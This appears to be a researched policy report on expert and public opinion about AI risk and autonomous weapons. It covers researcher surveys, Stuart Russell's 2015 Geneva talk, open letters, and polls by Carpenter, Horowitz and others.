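Individual sceptics were blunter. Andrew Ng, the chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, said he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. According to Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he thought such a danger might be hundreds or thousands of years away, and worried more about jobs. In *Review of "Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence"* (2017), Alan Bundy, an AI researcher at Edinburgh, praised the White House for "wisely" ignoring fears of machines supplanting people. A panel of prominent researchers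 convened by Stanford University wrote in 2016 that there was "no race of superhuman robots" on the way. Russell quoted this in IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, and was surprised that AI researchers themselves would call such machines impossible.

British MPs heard much the same in May 2016. According to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, Graham Stringer asked four witnesses whether AI might get out of control as it does in the film *Terminator*, where a weapons system becomes self-aware. Jennings said that would not trouble anyone in the room in their lifetime. Buckingham said they were "an awfully long way away" from it and that the witnesses all agreed. When Stringer asked about the more distant future, Nelson replied that it was "notoriously difficult to predict". The witnesses were surely right about the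 film, but they gave the MPs little idea of whether they accepted Bostrom's argument.

The most direct clash came that autumn, when Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, published his own survey under a headline saying that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. Russell and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale who also worked on the 2016 survey, replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had asked only when superintelligence would arrive. About two thirds of his respondents chose "more than 25 years", which he called beyond the foreseeable horizon, and he concluded that they saw no threat. Russell had chosen that answer himself. Dafoe and Russell wrote that, by the same logic, people should ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change.

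They were right that a question about dates can't show whether people see a threat, but their own evidence was weaker than it sounded. They said that more than half of the most-cited authors in Bostrom's survey gave at least a 15% chance to a bad or extremely bad outcome. Only 29 of the most-cited authors replied, so "more than half" could mean 15 people, and "bad" includes outcomes well short of catastrophe.

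In a short response, Etzioni apologised for quoting a colleague who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, but said that differences remained over the details. He told Inverse that harmful AI was reasonable to think about over 50 or 100 years, but not urgent.

### How the surveys and the sceptics could both be right

Some of the apparent conflict comes from the difference between expecting a catastrophe and thinking that one might happen. Suppose 100 researchers each put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%. They would all say yes to a survey asking whether the chance is at least 5%, but if their society asked whether they expect a catastrophe, they would all say no, and its president could honestly report that the members are sceptical.

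The 5% in the 2016 survey was also conditional on the machines arriving. A researcher who saw a 50% chance that they would arrive within 45 years, and a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome if they did, would put the chance of both at 0.5 × 0.05, or 2.5%. This estimate is rough because the danger could depend on when the machines arrive. A researcher with these views could call the fears exaggerated without contradicting the survey, and still support spending money on the problem.

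The wording of the questions had a large effect on the forecasts. Grace and her team asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation. The two questions are logically similar, but the combined forecast was 45 years for tasks and 122 for occupations. Smith and Koenig were discussing a different subject, AI far beyond human ability. Half of the researchers in the 2016 survey thought the argument for an "intelligence explosion" was unlikely to be broadly correct, and 29% thought it likely. This lends some support to Smith's remark about scepticism, if he meant a sudden leap to superintelligence and not every danger from advanced AI.

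Forecasts also varied with where researchers had studied. Those who had taken their first degree in Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task within 30 years, while those who had taken theirs in North America expected it to take 74. The White House consulted mainly American experts, so it probably heard later dates than a worldwide group of researchers would have given. Given gaps this large, ministers should not have relied much on any single forecast, including "decades away".

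The Slate Star Codex post *AI Researchers On AI Risk* listed prestigious researchers who took the risk seriously, and argued that this was not a controversy in the classical sense. Ng's remarks fit that view quite well. He told a conference in March 2016 that he didn't object to committees studying the danger but didn't want to sit on one, according to Fortune (2016). The dispute was over whether anyone should start work yet. A minister who wanted to leave the problem for later could cite most of the field in support, but would have found it harder to find experts who thought a modest amount of safety research was a waste of money.

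### Opinion in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now expect human-level AI much sooner and worry about it more, but they still disagree widely about how large the danger is. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) followed up in 2019 with people from the 2016 survey and found that forecasts for human-level AI had barely changed. The large shift came between 2022 and 2023, around the time ChatGPT made the technology widely known.

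The research group AI Impacts has run a series of surveys since 2016. It conducted the latest in December 2024 and published it in September 2026, according to Portfolio's Hungarian article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the previous round.

| Survey taken | Replies used | Even odds of human-level AI by | Chance of the worst outcomes |
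|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 (Müller and Bostrom) | 170 | 2040 | 18% (mean) |
| 2016 (Grace and colleagues) | 352 | 2061 | 5% (median) |
| 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | 2,778 | 2047 | 5% (median) |
| 2024 (Portfolio) | 1,580 | 2042 | 10% (median) |

The first row uses the easier definition of human-level AI, so its date isn't comparable with the others. In the last column, the 2012–13 and 2016 figures are about the effects of human-level machines, while the later ones are for human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" from future advances in AI. The rise from 5% to 10% between 2023 and 2024 is the better evidence that worry has grown, because both figures come from the same question.

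In the 2024 survey, 51% of researchers put the chance of human extinction or disempowerment at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more. Only about one in ten of those invited replied. According to Portfolio, the survey probably also included too few people from leading AI companies, because they now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts drew its sample.

Researchers' answers varied very widely. In 2023 the mean answer to the same question was 16.2%, more than three times the median, as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports. This happens when a minority gives very high numbers. Individual answers ranged from 0% to 100%, according to Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. The researchers didn't agree on the size of the risk, even if most of them thought it was too large to ignore.

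*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a different kind of study, found more agreement on nearer dangers. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds and gave 18 of them a more than 10% chance of catastrophic results within five years if the world carried on as usual. The bar for a catastrophe was fairly low, however, because a financial loss of over $100 billion would count, as would more than a million deaths.

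Prominent researchers still contradict each other in public. In September 2026, several of the field's pioneers backed an Anthropic researcher's warning about human extinction (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objected that such predictions are too vague to prove or disprove. Eric Xing of Carnegie Mellon University doubted that an AI system could make a virus capable of killing everyone, because so many laboratory steps have to go right.

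More technical knowledge may not settle these arguments. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that experts who disagree about whether general AI will transform society differ mainly in their beliefs about how technology changes over time, not about the technology itself. This probably explains some of the disagreement, but not all of it. Researchers do seem to respond to evidence when it is striking enough, since the forecast date for human-level AI moved 12 years closer between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

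The clearest change since 2016, when hardly anyone asked for a slowdown, may be in what researchers want done. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 of them, and nearly 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Sandle (2026), apparently describing the same survey in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported that more than half favoured slowing or stopping it. The sample is small, and almost half the respondents still expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run.

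## How did technical experts try to influence governments, and what did they achieve?

By 2015 many AI researchers agreed that autonomous weapons were dangerous, and few objected to a modest amount of safety research. This agreement could change policy only if officials heard about it and had some reason to follow it. Researchers gave talks, published open letters, held private meetings and gave evidence to committees. These efforts got autonomous weapons and AI safety discussed, but had far less effect on what governments decided.

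### When experts sway governments

An epistemic community is a network of recognised experts with a claim to be heard on policy. Haas (1992) wrote that its members share values, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy goal. In Haas's account, these experts gain influence because officials who face an unfamiliar technical problem often don't know what is in their own country's interest, so they ask specialists. The specialists explain what causes what, and the officials use this to work out what their country should want. If officials in several countries listen to the same network, their policies may converge. The influence lasts longest when the network gains power inside ministries and international organisations.

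In the same issue, *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) gave American specialists much of the credit for the idea of nuclear arms control. Adler described these specialists as several factions that shared some common ground against their rivals.

Haas did not think experts could overrule powerful states. One study in the issue, of British and American economic planning after the Second World War, found that experts could agree only in areas removed from the "political whirl", a condition that weapons policy rarely meets.

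In *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, Cross (2013) complained that most later research had looked only at scientists, usually in single cases. Cross also set out conditions that make experts persuasive, and Belfield (2020) applied them to AI researchers in *Activism by the AI Community*. Together with Haas's definition, these conditions suggest that experts have the most influence when they share beliefs, have access to officials, ask for something definite, and give their advice before governments have decided what to do.

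The July signatories shared beliefs in roughly Haas's sense. They expected autonomous weapons to cause an arms race, and they wanted a ban. The January signatories agreed that AI should do what people want, but they did not agree on how likely a catastrophe was or what governments should do about it. Unlike the January letter, the July letter also made a request definite enough for a diplomat to accept or refuse, although its definition of the weapons was vague.

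Whether the researchers were early or late in the debate on autonomous weapons depended on the country. Wareham counted 58 states that had spoken publicly about the weapons between 2013 and May 2015, mostly just to support holding talks. Chile, Denmark, Poland and four others spoke for the first time in April 2015, so many governments had probably not settled their views. But the researchers were late for the United States, whose agreement mattered much more than Chile's. The Pentagon had issued its policy in November 2012, about three months before Human Rights Watch first wrote to Russell on the subject. On long-run risk, the researchers were so early in every country that few officials had a decision to make, and so few had reason to ask for advice.

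Belfield mentions that experts also lacked the respected numbers that make them more persuasive to officials, because nobody could count the victims of weapons that armies had not yet used.

### Russell's talk in Geneva

The CCW invited Russell to speak on the first day of its April 2015 meeting, so lack of access was not the main problem. In Issues in Science and Technology, he recalled having three jobs: to clear up confusion about "autonomy", to judge whether the weapons were feasible, and to weigh the arguments for and against them. He admitted he had naively hoped to steer the discussion in a sensible direction.

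Russell doubted that moral arguments would move governments that distrusted one another's morals, so he appealed to national self-interest. A weapon that needs no human operator can be far smaller and cheaper than a tank or a soldier with a gun. A quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish could carry three grams of explosive, enough to kill a person at close range. A shipping container might hold a million of them, and since none would need supervision, an attacker could send them all at once. Russell concluded that they would become cheap, selective and scalable weapons of mass destruction. "Scalable" means that killing ten times as many people takes ten times as many weapons, but not ten times as many soldiers. Superpowers ought to worry at least as much as anyone, because their poorer enemies could afford the weapons too.

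By his account, the talk delighted the Cuban, Pakistani and Venezuelan ambassadors but annoyed the American and British delegations. He suspected both delegations were thinking about staying ahead of any enemy that developed AI weapons. Cuba and Pakistan already wanted a ban, so part of his success was with people who agreed with him beforehand.

Russell's account is one participant's recollection, published seven years later, and reports from April 2015 differ from it in some ways. One campaigner wrote in The New Atlantis (2015) that Russell had badly frightened the diplomats. The campaigner had read out the opening statement of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group that wanted states to consider prohibiting the weapons. Russell told the diplomats that computers could recognise faces and a thousand kinds of object as well as people could, and within milliseconds.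 He showed a video of small pilotless drones building something together, and said that the metal skeleton journalists liked to use to illustrate killer robots would be "embarrassingly slow, inaccurate, and ineffective" by comparison.

Russell appears more cautious in *Battle lines drawn around the legality of 'killer robots'* (Welsh, 2015). He said machines were superhuman at recognizing faces and gaits, but stressed that robots could not yet tell a combatant from a civilian. Both writers report his main point, that diplomats should ask where an arms race would end as well as whether a robot could obey the law.

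Neither report mentions the shipping container or weapons of mass destruction. Russell may have talked about both and the writers left them out, or he may have sharpened the argument later. The New Atlantis also reports that he asked whether the end of the arms race was "desirable for the human race", which appeals to humanity more than to any nation's self-interest. If the talk came across that way, the American and British delegations may not have heard the argument he designed for them. Neither report describes their reaction, though his account of it fits what both governments said that week.

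Wareham recorded the questions that followed. Canada asked how autonomous weapons might fit into a strategy of deterrence, a question that someone considering their use would ask. Britain asked what to do when every available choice is bad. Cuba asked about harm to civilians and the environment. ICRAC asked Russell for the AI community's position on the weapons. In April nobody could have given more than an impression of that position, but the July letter provided an answer.

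Russell's warnings had reached at least one major power. The New Atlantis reported that China's opening statement cited Russell and Hawking on the risk of superintelligent AI escaping control, in support of caution. The opening debate came before Russell's session, so the Chinese delegation had probably read his earlier articles.

Paul Scharre, who spoke in the same session, had helped to design the American policy during five years as a civilian in the Pentagon, and now worked at the Center for a New American Security. He took some of the dangers seriously, warning that because armies keep their software secret, none of them will know how an enemy's machines are programmed to respond. But he proposed that states negotiate "rules of the road" for operating the weapons, and ICRAC's speaker asked whether such talks would be an effort to legalise them. The Pentagon's representatives didn't have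 to dispute Russell's facts, because an expert on the same panel had offered a milder remedy.

Arms Control Today's *Debate on Autonomous Weapons Resumes* (2015) reports that by the end of the week the delegates widely agreed that it was important to control the weapons, but did not agree on how. They had mostly held that view before Russell spoke.

### Letters, visits and side events

Russell called his early efforts the standard policy script. He gave dozens of presentations, including several at the UN, took part in hundreds of interviews and events, and led a delegation of scientists to the White House. He concluded that none of this was enough. In October 2015, Tegmark and Bostrom spoke at a UN side event. Side events run alongside official meetings, and diplomats attend them to listen rather than to make decisions.

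Legislators were easier to reach. In 2016, British MPs recommended a standing commission similar to the one CSER and its allies had suggested, but ministers never set it up. According to Belfield, AI researchers and their allies also proposed and argued for Britain's advisory Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, one of the clearer cases of their advice becoming policy.

Vignard (2018), in *Manifestos and open letters*, thought that researchers relied too much on public statements. Few delegations at the CCW included anyone with technical training in AI, so diplomats needed help. Yet few scientists attended the meetings unless invited to speak, even though the CCW is unusually open to observers. Vignard warned that governments might dismiss letters sent from afar as advocacy. Legal scholars had done better by working through specific questions that autonomous weapons raise for the law of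 armed conflict. Computer scientists could have done the same for technical questions, such as how a weapon behaves in conditions its designers never tested or whether an enemy can fool it.

This criticism is fair, but it applies more to 2018 than to 2015. In 2015 diplomats wanted to know what the field thought, and a letter was a good way to tell them. In August 2017 researchers and company founders sent another letter, asking the CCW's members to prevent an arms race, but it added little because diplomats already knew the field's views.

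Vignard's kind of work would also have helped with verification, which governments worried about and few researchers had studied. During the Cold War, one treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Specialists built a detector that told the two apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes this case and says that nobody has a comparable test for AI systems. More than a decade after the July letter, Fujimoto and Benz were still urging AI researchers to take the lead on the problem.

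Russell eventually changed his approach. In late 2019 Tegmark brought together a small group of supporters and opponents of a ban at his house in Boston. After much unproductive debate, they considered banning only weapons below a minimum size and explosive load. This would have ruled out swarms of tiny drones but let the major powers keep developing autonomous submarines, tanks and aircraft. Russell thought this was better than nothing, though he worried that governments would in effect be accepting that machines may choose whom to kill, and that manufacturers would press for ever smaller weapons. But the proposal fit his argument from self-interest much better than a total ban did, because that argument was about cheap weapons in large numbers. The Americans might have been more receptive if he had brought it to Geneva in 2015.

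### Competing advice

Officials also heard from people who thought the warnings exaggerated. Tim Day of the US Chamber of Commerce told the White House in 2016 that fears of rogue AI misunderstood the technology, but he wanted scrutiny of people who use AI harmfully, whether by mistake or on purpose. According to MIRI's selection of the comments, Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center listed benefits that officials might overlook, including better autism screening, hearing for deaf people and sight for blind people. He wanted the government to promote consumer education and keep talking to developers. In January 2016 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, another Washington think tank, gave its annual Luddite Award, a mock prize for opponents of technology, to people who warned of an AI apocalypse.

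Hagemann also argued that private efforts were ahead of the government in thinking about these risks, and gave OpenAI as an example because it was a non-profit with no need to make money. But by 2020 Belfield was describing OpenAI as a company with a non-profit mission.

The people most worried about long-run risk gave much the same advice, so the lack of rules on that risk is hard to blame only on those who were less worried. Nate Soares of MIRI recommended "against broad regulatory interventions", because experts were so uncertain and AI could do so much good in the near future. He preferred technical research and, in the long term, incentives for developers to cooperate rather than race each other. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute asked for more funding for research on 18 topics, including how to interpret AI systems and how to keep them correctable. Hagemann quoted the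 institute in support of his own submission. These respondents disagreed about how seriously to take the danger, but hardly at all about regulation.

The two sides also didn't clearly disagree about safety research. In its submission, Google praised the kind of work that Bostrom's institute was recommending. Nobody had proposed rules, so business groups and think tanks can't have defeated any, though they may have made officials more relaxed about long-run risk.

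The arms industry's role in the weapons debate is less clear. Welsh thought Britain was protecting its drone industry, and pointed to Taranis, a stealth drone that BAE Systems was developing. But BAE's chairman, Roger Carr, said at a World Economic Forum debate in 2016 that delegating decisions to kill was "fundamentally wrong", and pledged that his company would never allow it. Russell probably faced more effective competition from people like Scharre, who had worked for the government and shared many of its assumptions.

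Industry became much more prominent once Congress was seriously considering rules. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) found that participants in a series of Senate subcommittee hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024 came overwhelmingly from technology companies. Lobbying therefore explains what governments did in the 2020s better than it explains what they did in 2015.

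### Do legislators respond to expertise?

The researchers' strategy assumed that officials pay attention to experts. Schiff and Schiff (2023) tested this assumption on American state legislators in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*. In late 2021, they worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 legislative offices an invitation to a webinar on AI policy. Each office received one of six versions at random. Two told a story, two gave neutral expert information with a fact sheet, and two, the controls, only described the think tank. One email in each pair presented AI as a matter of economic and technological competition, and the other as a matter of ethics. The competition story was about the rivalry between the United States and China, and the ethics story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error.

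Schiff and Schiff then measured whether anyone in the office clicked on the links, registered for the webinar or attended it. Compared with the control group, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%, which they treated as equally effective. These increases are relative, so if 50 of every 1,000 offices in the control group had responded (an invented figure), about 64 would have responded to expert information and 67 to a story. The ethical and economic versions did equally well. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) reports that this was true regardless of political party.

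The random assignment makes this good evidence about attention, but a click takes almost no effort, and the experiment did not measure whether any legislator introduced a bill or changed a vote. State legislators in 2021 also had different concerns from diplomats in 2015. Despite those limits, the result is mildly encouraging for the July signatories, who had both expertise and a vivid story. It also supports Russell's view that slides were not enough, which later led him to make the film *Slaughterbots*.

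Offices in states that had not yet passed any law on AI were more likely to engage, as the theory of epistemic communities predicts. Legislatures with more staff and money also engaged much more, so the legislators who most needed information were often the hardest to reach.

The political scientist Adam Zelizer ran an experiment on legislators' positions on actual bills. Working for a caucus in a southern state legislature, he briefed about 75 legislators in person, each on four bills chosen at random from 16. The Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise* presents the work as an optimistic account of lawmakers. But the setting was very favourable to the expert, because the bills already existed, the legislators would have to take a position on them, and the person briefing them belonged to the institution. Nobody advising on long-run risk in 2015 had any of these advantages.

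### Influence on the agenda and on decisions

Belfield argues that AI researchers put autonomous weapons "firmly on the international agenda" and played key roles in getting campaign groups and the UN to take up the issue. The dates support this for a small number of specialists. According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Campaigners Kit* (2020), roboticists and AI experts were the first to raise the alarm, years before seven organisations, including ICRAC, founded the campaign in October 2012. The CCW's members agreed to take up the subject in late 2013.

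The weapons had been on the agenda for more than a year before thousands of researchers signed the July letter, so the signatories could not have put them there. Even Russell joined only after Human Rights Watch asked him to, and he was confused at first. The UN's disarmament chief, Angela Kane, told the April 2015 meeting that civil society, especially the campaign, had played a critical role in "driving international attention to this issue".

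Belfield's claim is also broader than it sounds, because the paper's "AI community" includes campaigners and non-profit staff as well as researchers. On that definition the claim is almost certainly true, but it credits researchers with some of the work of professional campaigners. Belfield drew partly on interviews with activists and works at CSER, which had publicised both letters.

The letter may still have won over some of the governments that began to support a ban the following year. But campaigners were lobbying the same governments throughout, so it is hard to tell how much the researchers added.

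As Belfield accepts, they had much less effect on decisions, and by 2020 they had neither won a ban nor stopped military research. One explanation is that they were not united enough. In *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?*, Maas (2019) concluded from the history of nuclear weapons that organised groups of experts can be effective in bringing about arms control. But Belfield cites Maas and Kenneth Payne as doubting that the experts on military AI were coherent enough to match the specialists behind the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. The experts differed, for example, over "meaningful human control". The July signatories had built their request around that standard, but Maas argued in the same article that promises of it were largely inadequate because accidents with complex military AI were so hard to avoid.

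The AI researchers' lack of power inside the governments that mattered was a larger weakness than their disunity. They could visit the White House or address a conference, but officials with other priorities wrote the policy after the researchers left. Disunity probably isn't the main explanation, since the nuclear specialists whom Adler studied also had factions.

Two campaigns in 2018 support this view. In April, 50 researchers announced a boycott of a South Korean university, KAIST, over a research centre's links with an arms company, and KAIST soon stated that it would not work on autonomous weapons. The same month, more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme, and by June Google had said it would not renew the contract. These campaigners had power because universities and companies needed them and could not easily replace them, whereas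 a defence ministry that ignored the July letter lost nothing straight away. Their power was still limited, because the Pentagon could find other suppliers, and Fujimoto and Benz describe several later partnerships between arms contractors and leading AI companies.

The gap between attention and action was just as wide on long-run risk. Officials in Washington and MPs in London discussed the danger in 2016, but little policy followed. Advocates of AI ethics, who worried more about harms such as bias, later had a similar experience in the United States. *Looking through a policy window* found that they were remarkably successful in drawing attention to social and ethical questions but only partly successful in changing policy, because officials added these concerns to a traditional strategy of promoting innovation.

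## How much public pressure did governments face?

In polls between 2013 and 2016, more people opposed autonomous weapons than favoured them, and many were worried about AI in general. But the issue of autonomous weapons seems to have mattered so little to most voters that a government could side with its generals and expect to lose almost no votes.

### Opinion and salience

Opinion is the side people take on an issue, and salience is how much the issue matters to them compared with others. The difference is important because each person has one vote to cover every issue. Someone who dislikes autonomous weapons will usually still vote for the party they trust on taxes or hospitals.

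A government can do better by siding with a minority than with a majority more than twice its size, if people in the minority are more likely to change their vote over the issue. Suppose that out of 1,000 voters, 550 oppose the weapons and 260 favour them, roughly the American proportions in 2013. Suppose also, using invented percentages, that 1% of opponents and 5% of supporters would change their vote over the issue, the supporters perhaps because they work for arms companies. A government that backs a ban then gains five or six votes and loses 13.

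Pollsters measure salience most directly by asking people to name the most important problem facing the country, without giving them a list. When Gallup did this in the United States in 2015, the most common answers were the government, the economy, unemployment and immigration. A poll about AI can't measure salience this way, because the pollster has already raised the subject.

News coverage is a rougher measure of public pressure. Wareham counted at least 100 articles, broadcasts and similar items about the weapons in April 2015, from more than two dozen countries. Almost all of them were about the Geneva meeting or the reports that campaigners had published just before it. The New York Times, the Associated Press and Reuters ran no stories, nor did the Japanese media, which had covered the 2014 meeting.

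The July letter got much more attention. Arms Control Association's *Stopping 'Killer Robots'*, an article from October 2016, describes widespread media interest after the letter's release, and more than 11,000 people outside the field signed it within about a day. But signing online takes little effort, and a few days of summer headlines are weak evidence that the issue would affect anyone's vote that autumn.

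### What people told pollsters

*US Public Opinion on Autonomous Weapons* (Carpenter, 2013) reports a poll of 1,000 Americans that Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts, ran through YouGov in May 2013. The sample resembled the population in traits such as age, race, income and party, and the margin of error was 3.6 points. Carpenter told respondents that several nations were developing weapons that could decide what to fire at "without a human in the loop", and asked how they felt about the trend. 55% were opposed, 26% were in favour and 18% weren't sure. Strong opponents outnumbered strong supporters by almost four to one. Carpenter also asked about a campaign for a treaty requiring human involvement in every decision to kill, which 53% supported and 19% opposed, while 28% didn't know.

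People with military connections were more strongly opposed to autonomous weapons than the general public, according to Article 36's *Autonomous weapons, meaningful human control and the CCW*. This counts against the argument that the weapons would protect soldiers, which was the main reason supporters gave when Carpenter asked people to explain their answers. Opponents wrote more about foreign civilians and moral responsibility. Carpenter reported on the political science website Good Authority that there was no evidence that Americans believed robots might commit fewer war crimes because they have no emotions. The humanitarian case that American diplomats made in Geneva therefore had very little public support in the United States.

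The Open Roboethics initiative, a Canadian think tank, put a survey online in 14 languages to reach people outside the English-speaking world, and had 1,002 responses from 54 countries by November 2015. The initiative's *The Ethics and Governance of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2015) reports that 67% of respondents wanted an international ban on every type of autonomous weapon, on land, at sea and in the air, while 14% wanted no ban at all. If their country went to war, 71% would rather it used remotely operated weapons than autonomous ones, and 60% would rather be attacked by remotely operated ones.

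These figures are less reliable than Carpenter's. Anyone could take the survey, so people who already cared about robots were probably more likely to find it and finish it. Over a third of the respondents lived in the United States or Canada, and their average age was 34. The survey is better evidence about people's reasons than about the size of the majority. The most common reason for rejecting the weapons, chosen by 34%, was that humans should always make life-and-death decisions. Far fewer people cited doubts about whether the technology would work.

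Polls on AI in general also found considerable worry. In 2015, Monmouth University found that more than four in ten Americans were at least somewhat worried that AI could one day threaten humanity's existence. When YouGov polled British adults for the British Science Association in 2016, about a third thought AI was a threat to humanity's long-term survival, and more than half expected it to reduce the number of jobs. These numbers are surprisingly large for a danger that officials in both countries associated with films. But nobody had proposed a law on long-run risk that worried people could demand, so ministers never had to refuse such a demand.

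### Horowitz's experiment

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, thought that polls like Carpenter's showed only what people say before anybody has tried to persuade them. He asked one group of Americans a similar question with no context and got similar results, with 48% opposed to the weapons, 38% in favor and 15% unsure. Other groups first read about a situation in which the weapons might be useful. Some read that the weapons would protect American troops. Some read that they were more effective than the alternatives, and others that they were not. The groups differed only in what they had read, so any difference in their answers was probably due to the text.

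Public support for autonomous weapons rose when they seemed more necessary. Horowitz (2016), in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, concluded that opposition was "contextual" and that it was too early to say that the weapons violated the public conscience. This mattered legally as well as politically because campaigners were relying on the Martens Clause, which refers to the "dictates of public conscience", and opinion that changes with a sentence of context is a weak basis for a law.

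Carpenter replied in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) that Horowitz's experiment was one-sided because it described weapons that saved troops but not weapons that malfunctioned or slaughtered civilians. Carpenter also argued that conscience is what holds people back when breaking a rule would be useful, so an experiment that gives people a practical reason to break one doesn't measure conscience. Most Americans, for example, still opposed torture even when pollsters described cases in which it would work.

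Horowitz accepted that none of the scenarios made the weapons worse than the alternatives, and strongly suspected that one that did would increase opposition. The scenarios were meant to test how firm the opposition in Carpenter's poll was, so it made sense for them to push against it. By then Horowitz and Carpenter hardly disagreed about the facts, since Carpenter also thought public opinion was easy to manipulate.

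Carpenter seems right about the law, but a politician would probably learn more from Horowitz. Horowitz called autonomous weapons "not a hot button issue", and many of the answers may have been what political scientists call non-attitudes, opinions people make up on the spot about something they have never considered. Such opinions are easy to change. A government that wanted the weapons would presumably cite a threat and promise to protect the troops when it announced them, much as in the experiment. Campaigners could respond by describing civilian deaths, but the government would choose when to make the announcement.

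Later studies partly support both of them. In August 2018, Brookings, a Washington think tank, polled 2,000 American internet users and found that support for AI in warfare rose if adversaries were already developing it. The arms race that the July signatories feared might therefore weaken public opposition. In *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues reported an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China that included the kind of information Carpenter had missed, about the risk of hitting the wrong target. This information affected opinion in similar ways in all four countries, but whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. Chinese respondents were more supportive of the weapons than those in the other three countries.

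### Polls in the conference room

Diplomats saw survey results at several of their meetings. Carpenter presented the American poll at a lunchtime event in May 2014, and the Open Roboethics initiative presented its own at another side event in April 2015. Two days later, Horowitz described the experiment in the main session as an invited speaker.

The most detailed objection came from Peter Asaro, a philosopher and campaigner who spoke for ICRAC. He said Horowitz had confused people's views on autonomous weapons with their wish to protect their own troops. Asaro (2015), in *ICRAC second statement on Overarching Issues, 2015 CCW Expert Meeting*, also pointed out that the Open Roboethics survey gave people more context than Horowitz's, including a comparison with remotely operated drones, and still found a majority against autonomous weapons. He agreed that opinion is not the same as conscience,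 because majorities can be unjust to minorities. Sierra Leone's delegation also responded to Horowitz about the survey, and Russia's supported the earlier comments on it.

Throughout, people treated public opinion as evidence of what the law already required. Wareham's account of the week mentions no delegate who said voters at home were demanding a ban. That would probably have been a stronger argument, because a diplomat can dispute the meaning of "public conscience" for years but has to report a political problem to the minister.

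On 13 November 2015, AJung Moon of the Open Roboethics initiative told the CCW's annual meeting that 67% of respondents to a survey wanted a ban. Moon added that it would be wrong to treat one survey as an accurate measure of the public conscience, according to Robohub's *Open Roboethics initiative delivers statement to United Nations CCW* (2015). The member states agreed that day to another week of informal talks.

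### The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots

An organised group can make governments pay attention to an issue even if most voters don't care much about it. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched publicly in London on 23 April 2013, six months after its founding. By early 2021 it had 172 member organisations in 65 countries, according to Human Rights Watch.

Campaigners had very good access to the talks. Fifty went to Geneva in April 2015, including Nobel Peace Prize winners, roboticists and military veterans. Seven of the campaign's member organisations spoke in the main sessions, and three campaigners gave invited presentations in a personal capacity. Campaigners also met privately with most delegations, ran three side events, and posted updates on Twitter throughout the talks because there was no webcast.

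The campaign also had some influence on who spoke. All 18 experts at the 2014 meeting had been men, so in January 2015 the campaign sent the chair, Michael Biontino, an eight-page list of women who could speak. Ten of the 30 speakers that April were women. This was a success, but the chair could grant the request without asking any government to give something up.

The campaign aimed most of this work at diplomats and journalists. It also tried to reach a wider public, and Human Rights Watch translated its press release into nine languages. But the campaign had fifty people in Geneva and hardly any coverage in the largest American news outlets. It could make sure governments understood the case for a ban, but it had much less power to punish them for rejecting it. Warnings about long-run risk had even less organised support in 2015.

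### Why the landmine model fitted badly

Several of the campaign's leaders had worked on the bans on landmines and cluster munitions, and they used many of the same methods. Jody Williams, who spoke for the campaign in Geneva, had shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize for work against landmines. The landmine campaign had evidence anybody could understand. Mines had maimed people in dozens of countries, survivors could describe what had happened to them, and Diana, Princess of Wales, had been photographed walking through a minefield in Angola.

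Campaigners had no victims of autonomous weapons to point to in 2015. They had to ask the public to imagine the harm and to be angry with governments that mostly said they had no plans to cause it. The lack of victims helps to explain why the issue stayed a low priority for the public, but it can't be the whole explanation, because governments banned blinding lasers in 1995 before armies had used them widely.

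The campaigners also adopted a legal argument that suited landmines better. A landmine is indiscriminate because it explodes under soldiers and children alike, and supporters of a ban said autonomous weapons were indiscriminate too because they could not tell combatants from civilians. Rosert and Sauer, in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, pointed out that by this argument the weapons become acceptable once machines can tell the difference. A basic pressure-triggered mine cannot distinguish a child from a soldier, but image recognition was improving every year, and Russell was telling diplomats so from the same platform as the campaigners.

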